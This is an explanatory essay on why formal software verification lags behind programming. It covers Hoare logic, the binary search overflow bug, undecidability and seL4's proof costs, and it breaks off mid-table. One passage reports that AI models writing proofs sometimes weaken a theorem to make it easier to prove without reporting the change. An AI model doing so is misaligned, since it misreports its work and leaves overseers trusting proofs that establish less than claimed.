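# Why proving software correct lags behind building it, and whether AI can close the gap

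## What a program proof is and how the gap is measured

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program satisfies a stated property for every allowed input. Alan Turing published a proof of a program in 1949, before computers were used to check such proofs. *QED at Large*, a survey of the field (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), dates the first supporting tools to the early 1970s.

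Programs grew much faster than proofs did. The computer scientist Tony Hoare gave the field its basic rules in his 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, but he expected proofs of nontrivial programs to stay rare until much more powerful techniques arrived. In his 1983 *Programming pearls* column, Jon Bentley found "little more than talk" about automated verification. By 1996 telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code, yet Hoare wrote in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that little software of any kind had ever gone through a formal proof. The first proof of a general-purpose operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, came in 2009 and covered fewer than 10,000 lines.

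AI has now greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped researchers prove xv6, a small teaching kernel, correct in 102 days. Whether this closes the gap depends on how much of the gap came from that labour.

### Saying what a program must do

Proving a program correct requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. For a single function, the specification usually consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is what must be true before the function runs (for instance, that a list is in ascending order), and the postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. Hoare wrote this as P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes.

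He then gave one rule for each kind of statement. The rule for assignment works backwards. If x > 10 must hold after the statement x := x + 1, then x + 1 > 10 must hold before it, so the precondition is x > 9. Chaining such steps is enough to handle any straight-line code. Loops are harder because they may repeat any number of times, so nobody can follow every pass.

The solution is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For a loop, the reasoning is mathematical induction. If the condition holds before the first pass and each pass preserves it, it still holds whenever the loop stops. The loop's exit condition is also true at that point, and the two together must imply the postcondition. Hoare's notation only covers programs that finish, so proving that the loop stops requires a separate argument.

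### Binary search, proved

Binary search looks for a key in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain it. It is a few lines long but easy to get wrong. Meyer's *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* walks through a series of plausible versions that fail on tiny inputs. One runs forever when searching [0, 0] for 1, another reads past the end of the same array, and a third misses the only element of a one-element array.

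Here is the version Joshua Bloch wrote for Java's standard library, except that it returns a simpler value when the key is missing. The array a has n elements, at positions 0 to n − 1.

```
low = 0
high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2        (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < key:       low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  high = mid - 1
    else:                  return mid
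return "not found"
```

The precondition is that a is in ascending order. The postcondition is that the program returns a position holding the key if there is one, and "not found" otherwise. The invariant, which follows Meyer's proof of a close variant, has three clauses:

- 0 ≤ low ≤ high + 1 ≤ n, so the two markers stay in range;
- every element before position low is smaller than the key;
- every element after position high is larger than the key.

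At the start, low is 0 and high is n − 1. No elements lie before the first position or after the last, so the second and third clauses hold trivially.

Suppose the invariant holds and the loop runs once more. Since low ≤ high, their average rounded down lies between them, so mid is a valid position. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, then so is everything before it, because the array is in order, and moving low to mid + 1 keeps the second clause true. If a[mid] is larger than the key, then by the same reasoning high can move to mid − 1. In both cases the markers stay in range. If a[mid] equals the key, the program returns the right answer.

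When the loop ends without a match, low is greater than high, and the first clause then implies that low = high + 1. Every position in the array is therefore either before low or after high, and no element at those positions equals the key, so "not found" is correct.

The proof that the loop terminates uses the number of positions left to search, high − low + 1. Every pass that does not return removes at least mid from the range, so this number shrinks each time. It can never be negative, so the loop must end.

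### The same program on a 32-bit machine

The proof is sound for mathematical integers, but the program is wrong because a 32-bit signed integer, such as Java's int, cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The program fails, for example, when it searches a sorted array of 1,073,741,825 different elements (2³⁰ + 1) for the last one. Each comparison raises low until low and high both equal 1,073,741,824. Their sum should be 2,147,483,648, but this is one more than the maximum, so it wraps round to −2,147,483,648. The program halves that and tries to read the array at position −1,073,741,824. Java then stops with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable.

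The step that fails is the harmless-looking one, that the average of low and high lies between them. Bentley had relied on it in his book *Programming Pearls*, where he proved a binary search correct and then tested it too. The bug sat there for two decades before Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported it. He had made the same mistake in the Java library, where it went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. (Bloch put the threshold at 2³⁰ elements. For this version it is one more, since the last position is one less than the length.)

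The method of proof is not to blame, because Hoare had already allowed for overflow in 1969. He listed three things a machine might do: halt, stick at the largest number, or wrap round. He wrote that a proof that depends on one of these should quote it among its preconditions. Bentley also knew that his own proof was incomplete. Meyer points out that Bentley asked in the original column how one would show the program free of runtime errors, and gave "word overflow" as one example.

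The usual fix is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which is mathematically equivalent and never leaves the range. Bloch's first fix for C relied on an addition whose overflow the C standard leaves undefined, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader wrote in.

Binary search is the famous case, but there are others. *Automated Verification of Integer Overflow* (2019) reports 43 integer overflows in a collection of programs that automated provers had already passed. Modern tools catch the error when they are set to check for it. In *Binary Search Variants* (2026), the program verifier Dafny accepted 21 correct binary searches and rejected six faulty ones, including one whose midpoint calculation overflows. Dafny rejected that one because it could not prove an assertion, written into the program, that the sum stays within the 32-bit maximum.

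### What testing leaves out, and what proof does

A test runs the program on one input. Even a program that multiplies two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, as Meyer notes, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. Testers therefore try a sample of inputs, and often measure how much of the code the sample runs, but a sample can run all of the code and still miss a bug. *seL4*, the report on the kernel proof of 2009, gives a one-line example in which the program divides x by y if x < y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, one with x = 4, y = 2 and one with x = 8, y = 16, run every line, take every branch and pass, but the program divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1.

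A proof covers all possible inputs, provided its assumptions hold. The binary search proof covered every sorted array of every length, but one false assumption about addition was enough to make it miss the bug. A test covers only a tiny fraction of them, but it runs on the real machine with the real arithmetic, so it can expose an assumption that the prover never questioned. Exposing this one would have taken an array of over four gigabytes, a size Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s. Bloch concluded that programmers have to both prove and test their programs.

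### From one loop to a whole system

For a large program, pre- and postconditions on each function soon become unwieldy. Verifiers often write a second, simpler description of the entire system and prove refinement, which means that this abstract description allows every behaviour of the concrete program. In the *seL4* project, the abstract description of the scheduler, which decides what runs next, picks any task that is ready, or an idle task. A more detailed version searches queues in order of priority, and the C code does the same with pointers and arrays. To prove refinement, the team showed that each step of the more concrete version has a matching step in the more abstract one, and that the two states still correspond afterwards. If the C code refines the detailed version and the detailed version refines the abstract one, then the C code also refines the abstract one. The result is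 functional correctness, a much stronger property than not crashing, which means that the program behaves exactly as specified.

Most program proofs rely on two kinds of tool. One is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. For many logical formulas about numbers, arrays and bits, it can automatically determine whether any values make the formula true. To prove a claim, a user gives the solver the claim's negation. The claim holds if no values make the negation true, and any values that do are a counterexample.

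The survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* uses a small example to show how such a solver works. The solver must decide whether a number can be at least 3 or at least 5 without being at least 3. One component treats "at least 3" and "at least 5" as unrelated true-or-false variables and tries making the first false and the second true. An arithmetic component rejects this because any number that is at least 5 is also at least 3. The solver adds that fact to the formula, tries again, and finds no assignment left, so no such number exists. The article also covers binary search. When the solver uses a theory of 32-bit words instead of ideal integers, its counterexample is the one worked through above, with low and high both at 2³⁰.

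A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is software in which people or AI agents write out the proof themselves. A small core, the proof checker, then accepts or rejects it. The language can express almost any mathematical claim, but someone has to find the argument. Ringer and colleagues use this core to distinguish proof assistants from tools such as Dafny and the solver Z3. A proof assistant produces a proof that the checker can check separately, whereas users of Dafny or Z3 generally rely on the larger tool's verdict.

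The families overlap in practice. AutoProof, the verifier in Meyer's tutorial, takes a program with its invariant written in and passes the resulting formulas to Z3, so nobody writes the individual proof steps. But finding the invariant has traditionally been a human's job, as Furia, Meyer and Velder observe in *Loop invariants* (2012), though tools can now infer some invariants.

### Four measures of the gap

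"Proof lags behind programming" can mean at least four things.

The most obvious measure is effort per line proved. Microsoft once estimated that proving a 100,000-line hypervisor, a layer that runs several operating systems on one machine, would take about 60 programmer-years, or 0.6 years per thousand lines. The seL4 proof actually took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, nearly four times as much per line. Researchers often estimate effort from the proof-to-code ratio, which is lines of proof divided by lines of program. This was reasonable when people wrote the proofs, but the ratio is not much of a guide to effort when AI agents write them. seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. The xv6 proof, written by AI agents, has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of kernel code, a ratio of 240, yet it took only 102 days.

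Then there is the size of the largest system proved. Here xv6 changes nothing, as it is smaller than seL4.

Another measure is the share of deployed software that anyone has proved correct, but no one has a full count of either the proved software or the deployed software. The amount of proved code can grow while its share falls, if people and AI systems produce unproved code even faster. A low share does not necessarily lead to disaster. Hoare cited an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers, in which software errors explained only about ten. He credited the low number to design reviews, testing and years of fixing faults in use.

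The last factor is the strength of the property proved, which headline figures often leave out. According to *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, one developer with solver-based tools can check limited properties across several hundred thousand lines. The hypervisor estimate was for functional correctness, on far less code. Strength also depends on how close the proof gets to the code the machine runs. The original seL4 theorem is about C code and assumes that the compiler translates it correctly, whereas *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* proves its theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel. The xv6 proof therefore covers less code than the 2009 seL4 proof but reaches a lower level.

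### Which causes would survive free proofs

Part of the gap comes from the labour of writing out proof steps, finding invariants, and repairing proofs after someone changes the code. Other causes are structural, meaning they would remain even if that labour cost almost nothing.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is a first-hand account of an AI agent writing a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the author months by hand. It also warns that the models sometimes weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, without reporting the change, and that users still have to trust the specification and the proof checker. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that machine checking pays for itself at the speed AI works, but concedes that generative AI has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting a proof.

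Bentley's bug had both kinds of cause. One was labour, because a second proof covering the machine's own arithmetic would have been tedious to write by hand in 1983. A solver now does that proof automatically, but someone still has to decide that overflow matters and choose a model of arithmetic that includes it, or else write the assertion that Dafny then fails to prove.

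## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

Logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can check all other programs. The theorem will stay true however easy proofs become, but it only covers a checker that has to work on every program. People who verify software can choose which programs to prove correct and how to write them, so the theorem may not be a structural cause of the gap.

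### Halting and Rice's theorem

The halting theorem, which goes back to Turing's work of 1936, states that no program can determine, for every program P and every input x, whether P eventually stops when it runs on x. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "loops". When D runs on its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

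Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended this to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. In its modern form, his theorem covers every non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program does, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Returns the square of its input" meets both conditions, but "contains a while loop" is not semantic because it depends on the program's text.

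The proof turns a checker for any such property into a checker for halting. Take squaring first. Given a program P and an input x, write this new program:

```
T(n):
    run P on x, and ignore the result
    return n * n
```

If P stops on x, T returns the square of every input. If P runs forever, T never returns anything. A checker that could always determine whether T computes squares could therefore always determine whether P stops on x, which no checker can do.

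For the general case, take any non-trivial semantic property, and suppose that a program that always loops lacks it. (If it has the property, use the opposite property, since a checker for one also works for the other.) Pick a program B that has the property, and replace the second line of T with "run B on n". T now behaves like B if P stops on x, and loops forever otherwise. T therefore has the property exactly when P stops on x, so a checker for the property would again solve the halting problem.

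Therefore, no algorithm correctly decides a non-trivial behavioural property for all programs. Any automatic checker will, on some programs, give a wrong answer, run forever or give up. Giving up is usually the best of these. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes checkers that output HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Such a checker can be useful even if it often outputs UNKNOWN.

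### Proving one program at a time

The theorem does not stop anyone from proving a particular program. Rice wrote as much himself: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers is a small example:

```
while b > 0:
    (a, b) = (b, remainder of a divided by b)
```

A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so b shrinks on every pass. It never becomes negative, so the loop stops for every input.

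A much larger example comes from Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Each one follows a finite table of rules, whose size depends on the machine's number of states. The fifth Busy Beaver value is the most steps that a five-state, two-symbol machine can take before stopping if it starts on a blank tape. To find it, someone has to settle the halting problem for every such machine. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value.

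In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in Coq that the value is 47,176,870. They first cut nearly 17 trillion machines to 181,385,789 by skipping redundant ones. No single checker could work for all Turing machines, so they ran the rest through a series of specialised checkers. Most of these searched for an invariant, here a set of configurations that includes every one the machine reaches, contains none in which it halts, and has no step leading out of it. The checkers left 13 machines that needed individual proofs. One of these machines enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines.

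Larger machines can encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so proving that it never halts means proving that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Another, with 744 states, does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. Determining whether such a machine halts is as hard as settling the question it encodes.

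### Choosing programs that are easy to prove

Builders have a further advantage over a universal checker, because they can write a program so that the proof is easy. Suppose a program must never read outside an array of n elements. Its builder can send every read through one small function:

```
read(i):
    if 0 <= i < n:  return a[i]
    else:           stop with an error
```

The proof only has to cover these lines and show that nothing else in the program accesses the array. The rest of the program can be arbitrarily complicated, and the proof doesn't have to establish whether it halts.

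Restricting the programming language can also make some questions decidable. If every loop has to fix its number of passes before it starts, every program stops. Other questions stay undecidable, as Rice pointed out for a class of functions with this restriction. For example, a program could receive a number t, simulate a particular Turing machine for t steps, and return 0 if the machine has halted by then and 1 otherwise. This program always stops, but deciding whether it returns 0 for some t means deciding whether the Turing machine halts.

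In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the builder's approach to AI. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, and propose assembling models from a finite set of operations already proved aligned. This requires a property that still holds when the operations are combined. For example, if two programs never read outside an array, running one after the other won't either. A spending limit of $100 may not hold, because two programs that each stay within it can together spend $200.

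Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is more pessimistic. He uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine, for AI systems in general, whether a safety property will still hold after a system next changes its own code. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certificates of safety. That conclusion is too strong, because if the guarded read function is the only route to the array and sits outside the code that the system can rewrite, every later version will stay within the array, however much its behaviour changes. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such shields and says they sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, but in this case the system gives up only the ability to read outside the array.

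### Does every safe system have a proof?

Rice's theorem limits automatic checking, but it leaves open whether a safe system always has a proof that someone could find. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) warned that where no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very likely find vulnerabilities. In an online discussion of a sceptical essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro went further and argued that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. He based this on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any property that holds in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms.

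The completeness theorem guarantees a proof of any statement that is true in every model of a set of first-order axioms. A model is a structure in which the axioms are true, and axioms are first-order if "for all" and "there exists" apply to individual objects such as numbers, not to sets of them. But a program's safety concerns only one model, the ordinary whole numbers that count its steps. The usual axioms of arithmetic also have non-standard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers followed by extra "infinite" ones. A statement can be true of the ordinary numbers but false in one of these models, and then the theorem does not guarantee a proof.

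A floodgate controller could be programmed to search through every possible proof in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and open the gate if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the gate stays shut forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so ZF cannot prove that the gate stays shut. In some non-standard models, the controller does find a contradiction, but only after an "infinite" number of steps that no real machine could take. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state Turing machine that does this kind of search. A missing proof therefore need not mean that there is a vulnerability for an attacker to exploit.

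Omohundro's argument does work for some systems. If a machine has finitely many states, a list of everything it can do is a proof, though it may be absurdly long. Some theories are also complete, meaning every statement in their language has either a proof or a disproof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives two examples: the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and the first-order theory of real numbers with addition and multiplication. A safe controller therefore has a proof of safety if its safety can be expressed as a statement in the real-number theory, such as an inequality between polynomials.

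Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related limit by comparing what a formal system can describe with the information in individual cases, and this limit holds regardless of computing power. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises, unprovability is always relative to a particular system. A stronger system may prove a statement that a weaker one cannot, and in the worst case one can add the statement as an axiom. For a verifier, the new axiom becomes part of the trusted base, which is everything a proof assumes without proving.

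Goodstein's theorem is a natural example. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the second changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, so a program that computes the sequence until it gets there always stops. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the theorem cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for whole numbers. Goodstein's proof used stronger methods.

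Ordinary software rarely needs anything so exotic. The binary search proof, for example, used only induction and a shrinking range. Because of incompleteness, though, a proof assistant can never prove that its own logic is consistent. Users have to take this on trust or prove it in a stronger logic, which they must then trust instead.

### A limit on accurate, trusted AI systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use the same kind of self-reference to prove that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once. (An earlier version of the paper used "safe" for accurate and "AGI" for human-level.) The result depends on strict definitions:

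- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A human-level system has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest case, the AI system, A, is deterministic and always answers. Its task is to say whether a given program stops, and it gets this one:

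```
G:
    if A(G) = "stops":  loop forever
    else:               stop
```

If A answered "stops", G would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G stops. A cannot give that answer, so it is not human-level.

The human's proof assumes that A is accurate and fails if it isn't. The theorem also doesn't give humans a general advantage over machines. A second AI system could solve G, although a different program would pose the same problem for it. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

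The problem remains even when the question is only whether a program stops within T steps. For any T, the paper constructs a program that does not, and anyone who trusts A can give a short proof of this. A itself must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. The result extends to whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided A always stops and never enters such a state itself.

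The theorem matters little for practical verification, because G has to call the system that checks it, and an operating system kernel does not call its verifier. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, but they add that such calls may become plausible with general-purpose AI. For instance, an AI agent might have to check software that calls the same model. Even then, the agent could return "don't know", and the developers could change the software or use another verifier.

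### State explosion

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a real computer has finitely many states, so a program could in principle check them all. The obstacle is the number of states. A system of n components with k states each has kⁿ combinations, and this growth is known as state explosion. Ten components with four states each have about a million combinations (4¹⁰), which a computer can check almost instantly. Forty such components have about 1.2 × 10²⁴ (4⁴⁰), which would take about 38 million years to check at a billion a second. A single kilobyte of memory, with 8,192 bits, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

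Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but notes that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and nobody knows a fast method for all such problems.

A proof can usually avoid listing the states. If each of the forty components stays safe whatever the others do, checking the four states of each one separately takes 40 × 4 = 160 checks. The binary search invariant covers arrays of every length in three short clauses. When safety depends on how the components interact, someone has to find an invariant that connects them, and AI can now take over this kind of work. Finding one is hardest for systems that nobody designed around such an invariant, such as large neural networks.

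## seL4: what it cost to prove an operating system kernel

The developers of the seL4 kernel finished its functional correctness proof on 29 July 2009. They recorded how much effort each part took and have maintained the proof since, so the project is unusually good evidence of how much work a large proof takes when people write it by hand.

A bug anywhere in a kernel can damage everything else on the machine. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, estimates in a 2026 article, *seL4*, that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 because it is a microkernel. It provides threads, protected memory, messages between programs and access control, and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs.

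The team also designed the kernel to be easy to prove, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. Most system calls first check their arguments without changing anything, then carry out the request in a phase that cannot fail, so nobody has to prove that the kernel can undo half-finished work. Interrupts stay off while the kernel runs, except at a few chosen points, so the proof can mostly ignore interruptions by other code. The programmers also avoided some features of C, such as goto and calls through function pointers.

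### Three descriptions of one kernel

The original proof in Isabelle connects an abstract specification of what each system call does, an executable specification that adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code.

The developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle to give the executable specification. They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast. The proof doesn't rely on either translation being right, because it compares the results directly. One half, the design proof, shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one. The other half, the code proof, shows that the C code refines the executable specification. User programs can do anything in the model, so the theorem also covers malicious ones.

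### One refinement step

The scheduler shows how one step of the proof works. Simplified, its two specifications are:

```
Abstract:
    switch to any ready thread, or to the idle thread

Executable:
    for each priority, from highest to lowest:
        for each thread in that priority's queue:
            if the thread is ready:  switch to it and stop
            else:                    remove it from the queue
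    switch to the idle thread
```

Forward simulation, the method of matching steps, uses a relation R that pairs abstract and executable states describing the same situation. In this example, R holds if both states have the same threads, the same ready threads, and the same running thread. R ignores the queues because the abstract state has none. The team then has to prove that if R holds before an executable step, some abstract step makes R hold between the two resulting states.

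Suppose threads A and B are ready, with priorities 200 and 100, and thread C has priority 250 but is waiting for a message. The executable version finds C first, removes it from its queue, and switches to A. The abstract version may switch to A, B or the idle thread. If it picks A, the two states match again.

The general argument has two cases. If the search finds a thread, it has just checked that the thread is ready. By R, the thread is also ready in the abstract state, so the abstract version could have picked it too. If the search finds nothing, both versions can switch to the idle thread. Once the team has proved that the abstract version can match every kind of step, induction extends the result to every run of the kernel.

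A hidden assumption is that the queues contain only real threads. A corrupted entry could point to memory that holds something else. Ruling this out requires an invariant that every kernel operation has to preserve, including operations unrelated to scheduling.

The guarantee that urgent work runs first comes from the code proof, which shows that the C code follows the priority search. The design proof alone doesn't provide it, because the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick the idle thread even when other threads are ready, so a scheduler that always idled would satisfy the specification.

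The code proof also has to deal with pointers. When a queued, ready thread's priority changes, the C code removes the thread from its old queue, adds it to the new one, and only then records the new priority. The thread is briefly in a queue that doesn't match its recorded priority, so the proof has to show that the two match again before anything relies on it. It also has to rule out crashes, invalid memory accesses and violations of the C standard.

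### Down to the binary and up to security

The 2009 theorem assumed that the C compiler was correct. A later project removed that assumption by comparing the compiled kernel with the C code, one function at a time. A tool uses a model of the processor to work out what each compiled function does, and SMT solvers check that this refines the C version. With a light compiler optimisation setting, the check succeeded for every function that the C proof had covered. With the stronger setting that the kernel normally uses, it had succeeded for only 214 of 266 functions by 2014, partly because the compiler merges functions and rearranges loops. The result now depends on the comparison tool and the solvers being correct, but no longer on the whole compiler.

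Functional correctness also does not show that the specification describes a secure kernel. The team therefore proved that seL4 can enforce integrity (no program changes data without permission) and confidentiality (no program learns data without permission). The integrity proof took only 7.4 person-months because the team could prove the property for the abstract specification, and refinement then extended it to the code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving it directly for the code would have taken about ten times as long.

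Refinement doesn't preserve confidentiality so easily. Suppose the specification lets the scheduler pick thread A or B, and the kernel picks A whenever a secret bit is 1. The kernel still refines the specification, but anyone who sees which thread runs learns the bit. To prevent this, the team had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. The confidentiality proofs took another 20.4 person-months.

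### Reconciling the figures

The most careful account of the original effort is the one by Klein and colleagues:

| Part | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| General tools and proof libraries | 9.0 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Design proof | 8.0 |
| Code proof | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **22.7** |

The often-quoted 20 person-years covers the proof but not the 2.2 spent building the kernel. Another common figure is 25, which Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. He attributes about 12 of the 25 to the kernel proof itself. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the team worked, also give 12, plus 10 for the formal frameworks. In the table, the specifications and the two halves of the proof add up to 11.5. A message on the seL4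 mailing list recommends the 2014 figures over the older 25.

The line counts vary too. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, but the proof covers only 7,500 lines of the C because it excludes the code that starts the kernel. The same page says all 200,000 lines of Isabelle were written manually, but Heiser says on his blog that this total includes some automatically generated proofs and that people wrote 165,000 lines.

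The cost per line is the most confusing figure. Klein and colleagues arrive at $362 per line for the whole 22.7 person-years. Klein had earlier given $700 for all 25 person-years and under $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel. Over 8,700 lines, the earlier figures imply about $240,000 per person-year and the later one about $140,000, so the similarity between $350 and $362 is a coincidence. In his 2016 blog post *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, Heiser gives "less than $400" and says this excludes tools and libraries. The $362 includes them, and would be about $220 without them.

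Whether this is expensive depends on the comparison. An industry rule of thumb for the second-highest level of Common Criteria, a security certification scheme, is $1,000 per line, and that level doesn't require a proof about the code. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, since certification mostly concerns security and involves more than verification. seL4 was expensive compared with ordinary software, taking more than five times the 4 person-years that a standard estimating tool gave for a conventionally built kernel of its size. The team expected a second, similar kernel to take only 8 person-years including the proof, twice the conventional estimate.

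### Where the effort went

Almost half of the proof effort went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, such as a precise model of C. Writing the specifications took only half a person-year, though the design proof later led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification. About half of the changes made during that proof fixed errors in the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

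Invariants took 80% of the effort in the design proof, or about 6.4 person-years. There were about 80 of them for the executable specification alone. They took so much work because almost everything in a microkernel can affect everything else. If scheduler queues are doubly linked lists, for example, each backward link has to point to the right thread, and the team had to prove that no pointer operation anywhere in the kernel breaks this. A team that tried to prove UCLA Secure Unix correct in the 1970s also concluded that invariants dominated the work. After five person-years, it had finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the code proofs.

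The invariants were useful to the programmers too. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it has to check that nothing else refers to that block. The invariants let it do this with a quick pointer comparison instead of a search of the whole system. They also helped reduce one 20-line optimisation to a single line.

Testing and early use had turned up 16 bugs in the C code before the code proof began in earnest, and the proof found another 144. Most were simple slips. In one, the Arm interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but part of the code checked for zero instead. Many of these slips could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

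### How proofs grow with size

Three studies of the seL4 project looked for ways to predict how much effort a proof takes. One found that the length of a system call's C code rises roughly linearly with the length of its specification. Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) found the same kind of relationship between lines of proof and person-weeks across nine parts of the project.

The third result is less encouraging for large systems. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) compared the size of formal statements, measured by the number of different definitions in each, with the length of their proofs. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, the data covered 15,018 lemmas, the small theorems that make up a larger proof. Proof length grew roughly with the square of statement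 size, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long.

One explanation is that each operation has to preserve each invariant, so doubling the number of both quadruples the number of combinations to prove.

If the same rule held for whole systems, a specification ten times the size of seL4's would need a hundred times the proof, or 1,100 person-years of work compared with 11 for the original. The evidence that it does is weak. Klein, Andronick and colleagues point out in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the three studies measured different things, and that the link from individual lemmas to whole specifications still needs work. In most cases the pattern is also much weaker unless you ignore definitions that the proof never uses, and nobody knows for certain which those are until the proof is finished. A wider study of about 200 Isabelle articles found a good fit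 in only about 50, though software proofs fitted best.

Dividing a system into independent modules should help. By the same rule, ten modules the size of seL4 would need about 110 person-years, plus the work of proving that they fit together. Heiser doubts that seL4 itself could benefit, describing a microkernel as "the black gunk that's left when you pull all the easy bits out". The programs that run on seL4 are better candidates. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines. Its Ethernet driver for one chip has 569 lines, while the Linux equivalent has 4,775. Because seL4 keeps the components apart, each can have its own proof, and early trials with automated tools suggest this is feasible.

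A system can also be large if most of it doesn't need a proof. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to one of two secret networks at a time and must never pass information between them. It runs several copies of Linux, each about a million lines of code, and treats them all as potentially hostile. The only program on top of seL4 that must be trusted is a manager of about 2,000 lines, which wipes everything and starts a fresh copy of Linux whenever the user switches networks.

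All three studies examined proofs written by people. AI agents reduce the effort needed for each line of proof, but they don't change the number of combinations of operations and invariants.

### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Papers on verified systems often compare their proof-to-code ratio with seL4's and present a lower one as progress. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), Heiser calls the ratio "a meaningless metric", mainly because it doesn't reflect how much the proof establishes.

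He uses a sorting function as his example. If the proof shows only that the output is in ascending order and as long as the input, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input would still allow [1, 0, 1] to become [0, 0, 1]. A full specification also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each addition makes the proof longer while the code stays the same, so the most complete proof has the worst ratio of proof to code.

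Heiser argues that proof size should instead be compared with the square of the specification's size. The first four columns of figures below come from his post, with sizes in thousands of lines. The last column is the proof size divided by the square of the specification size.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
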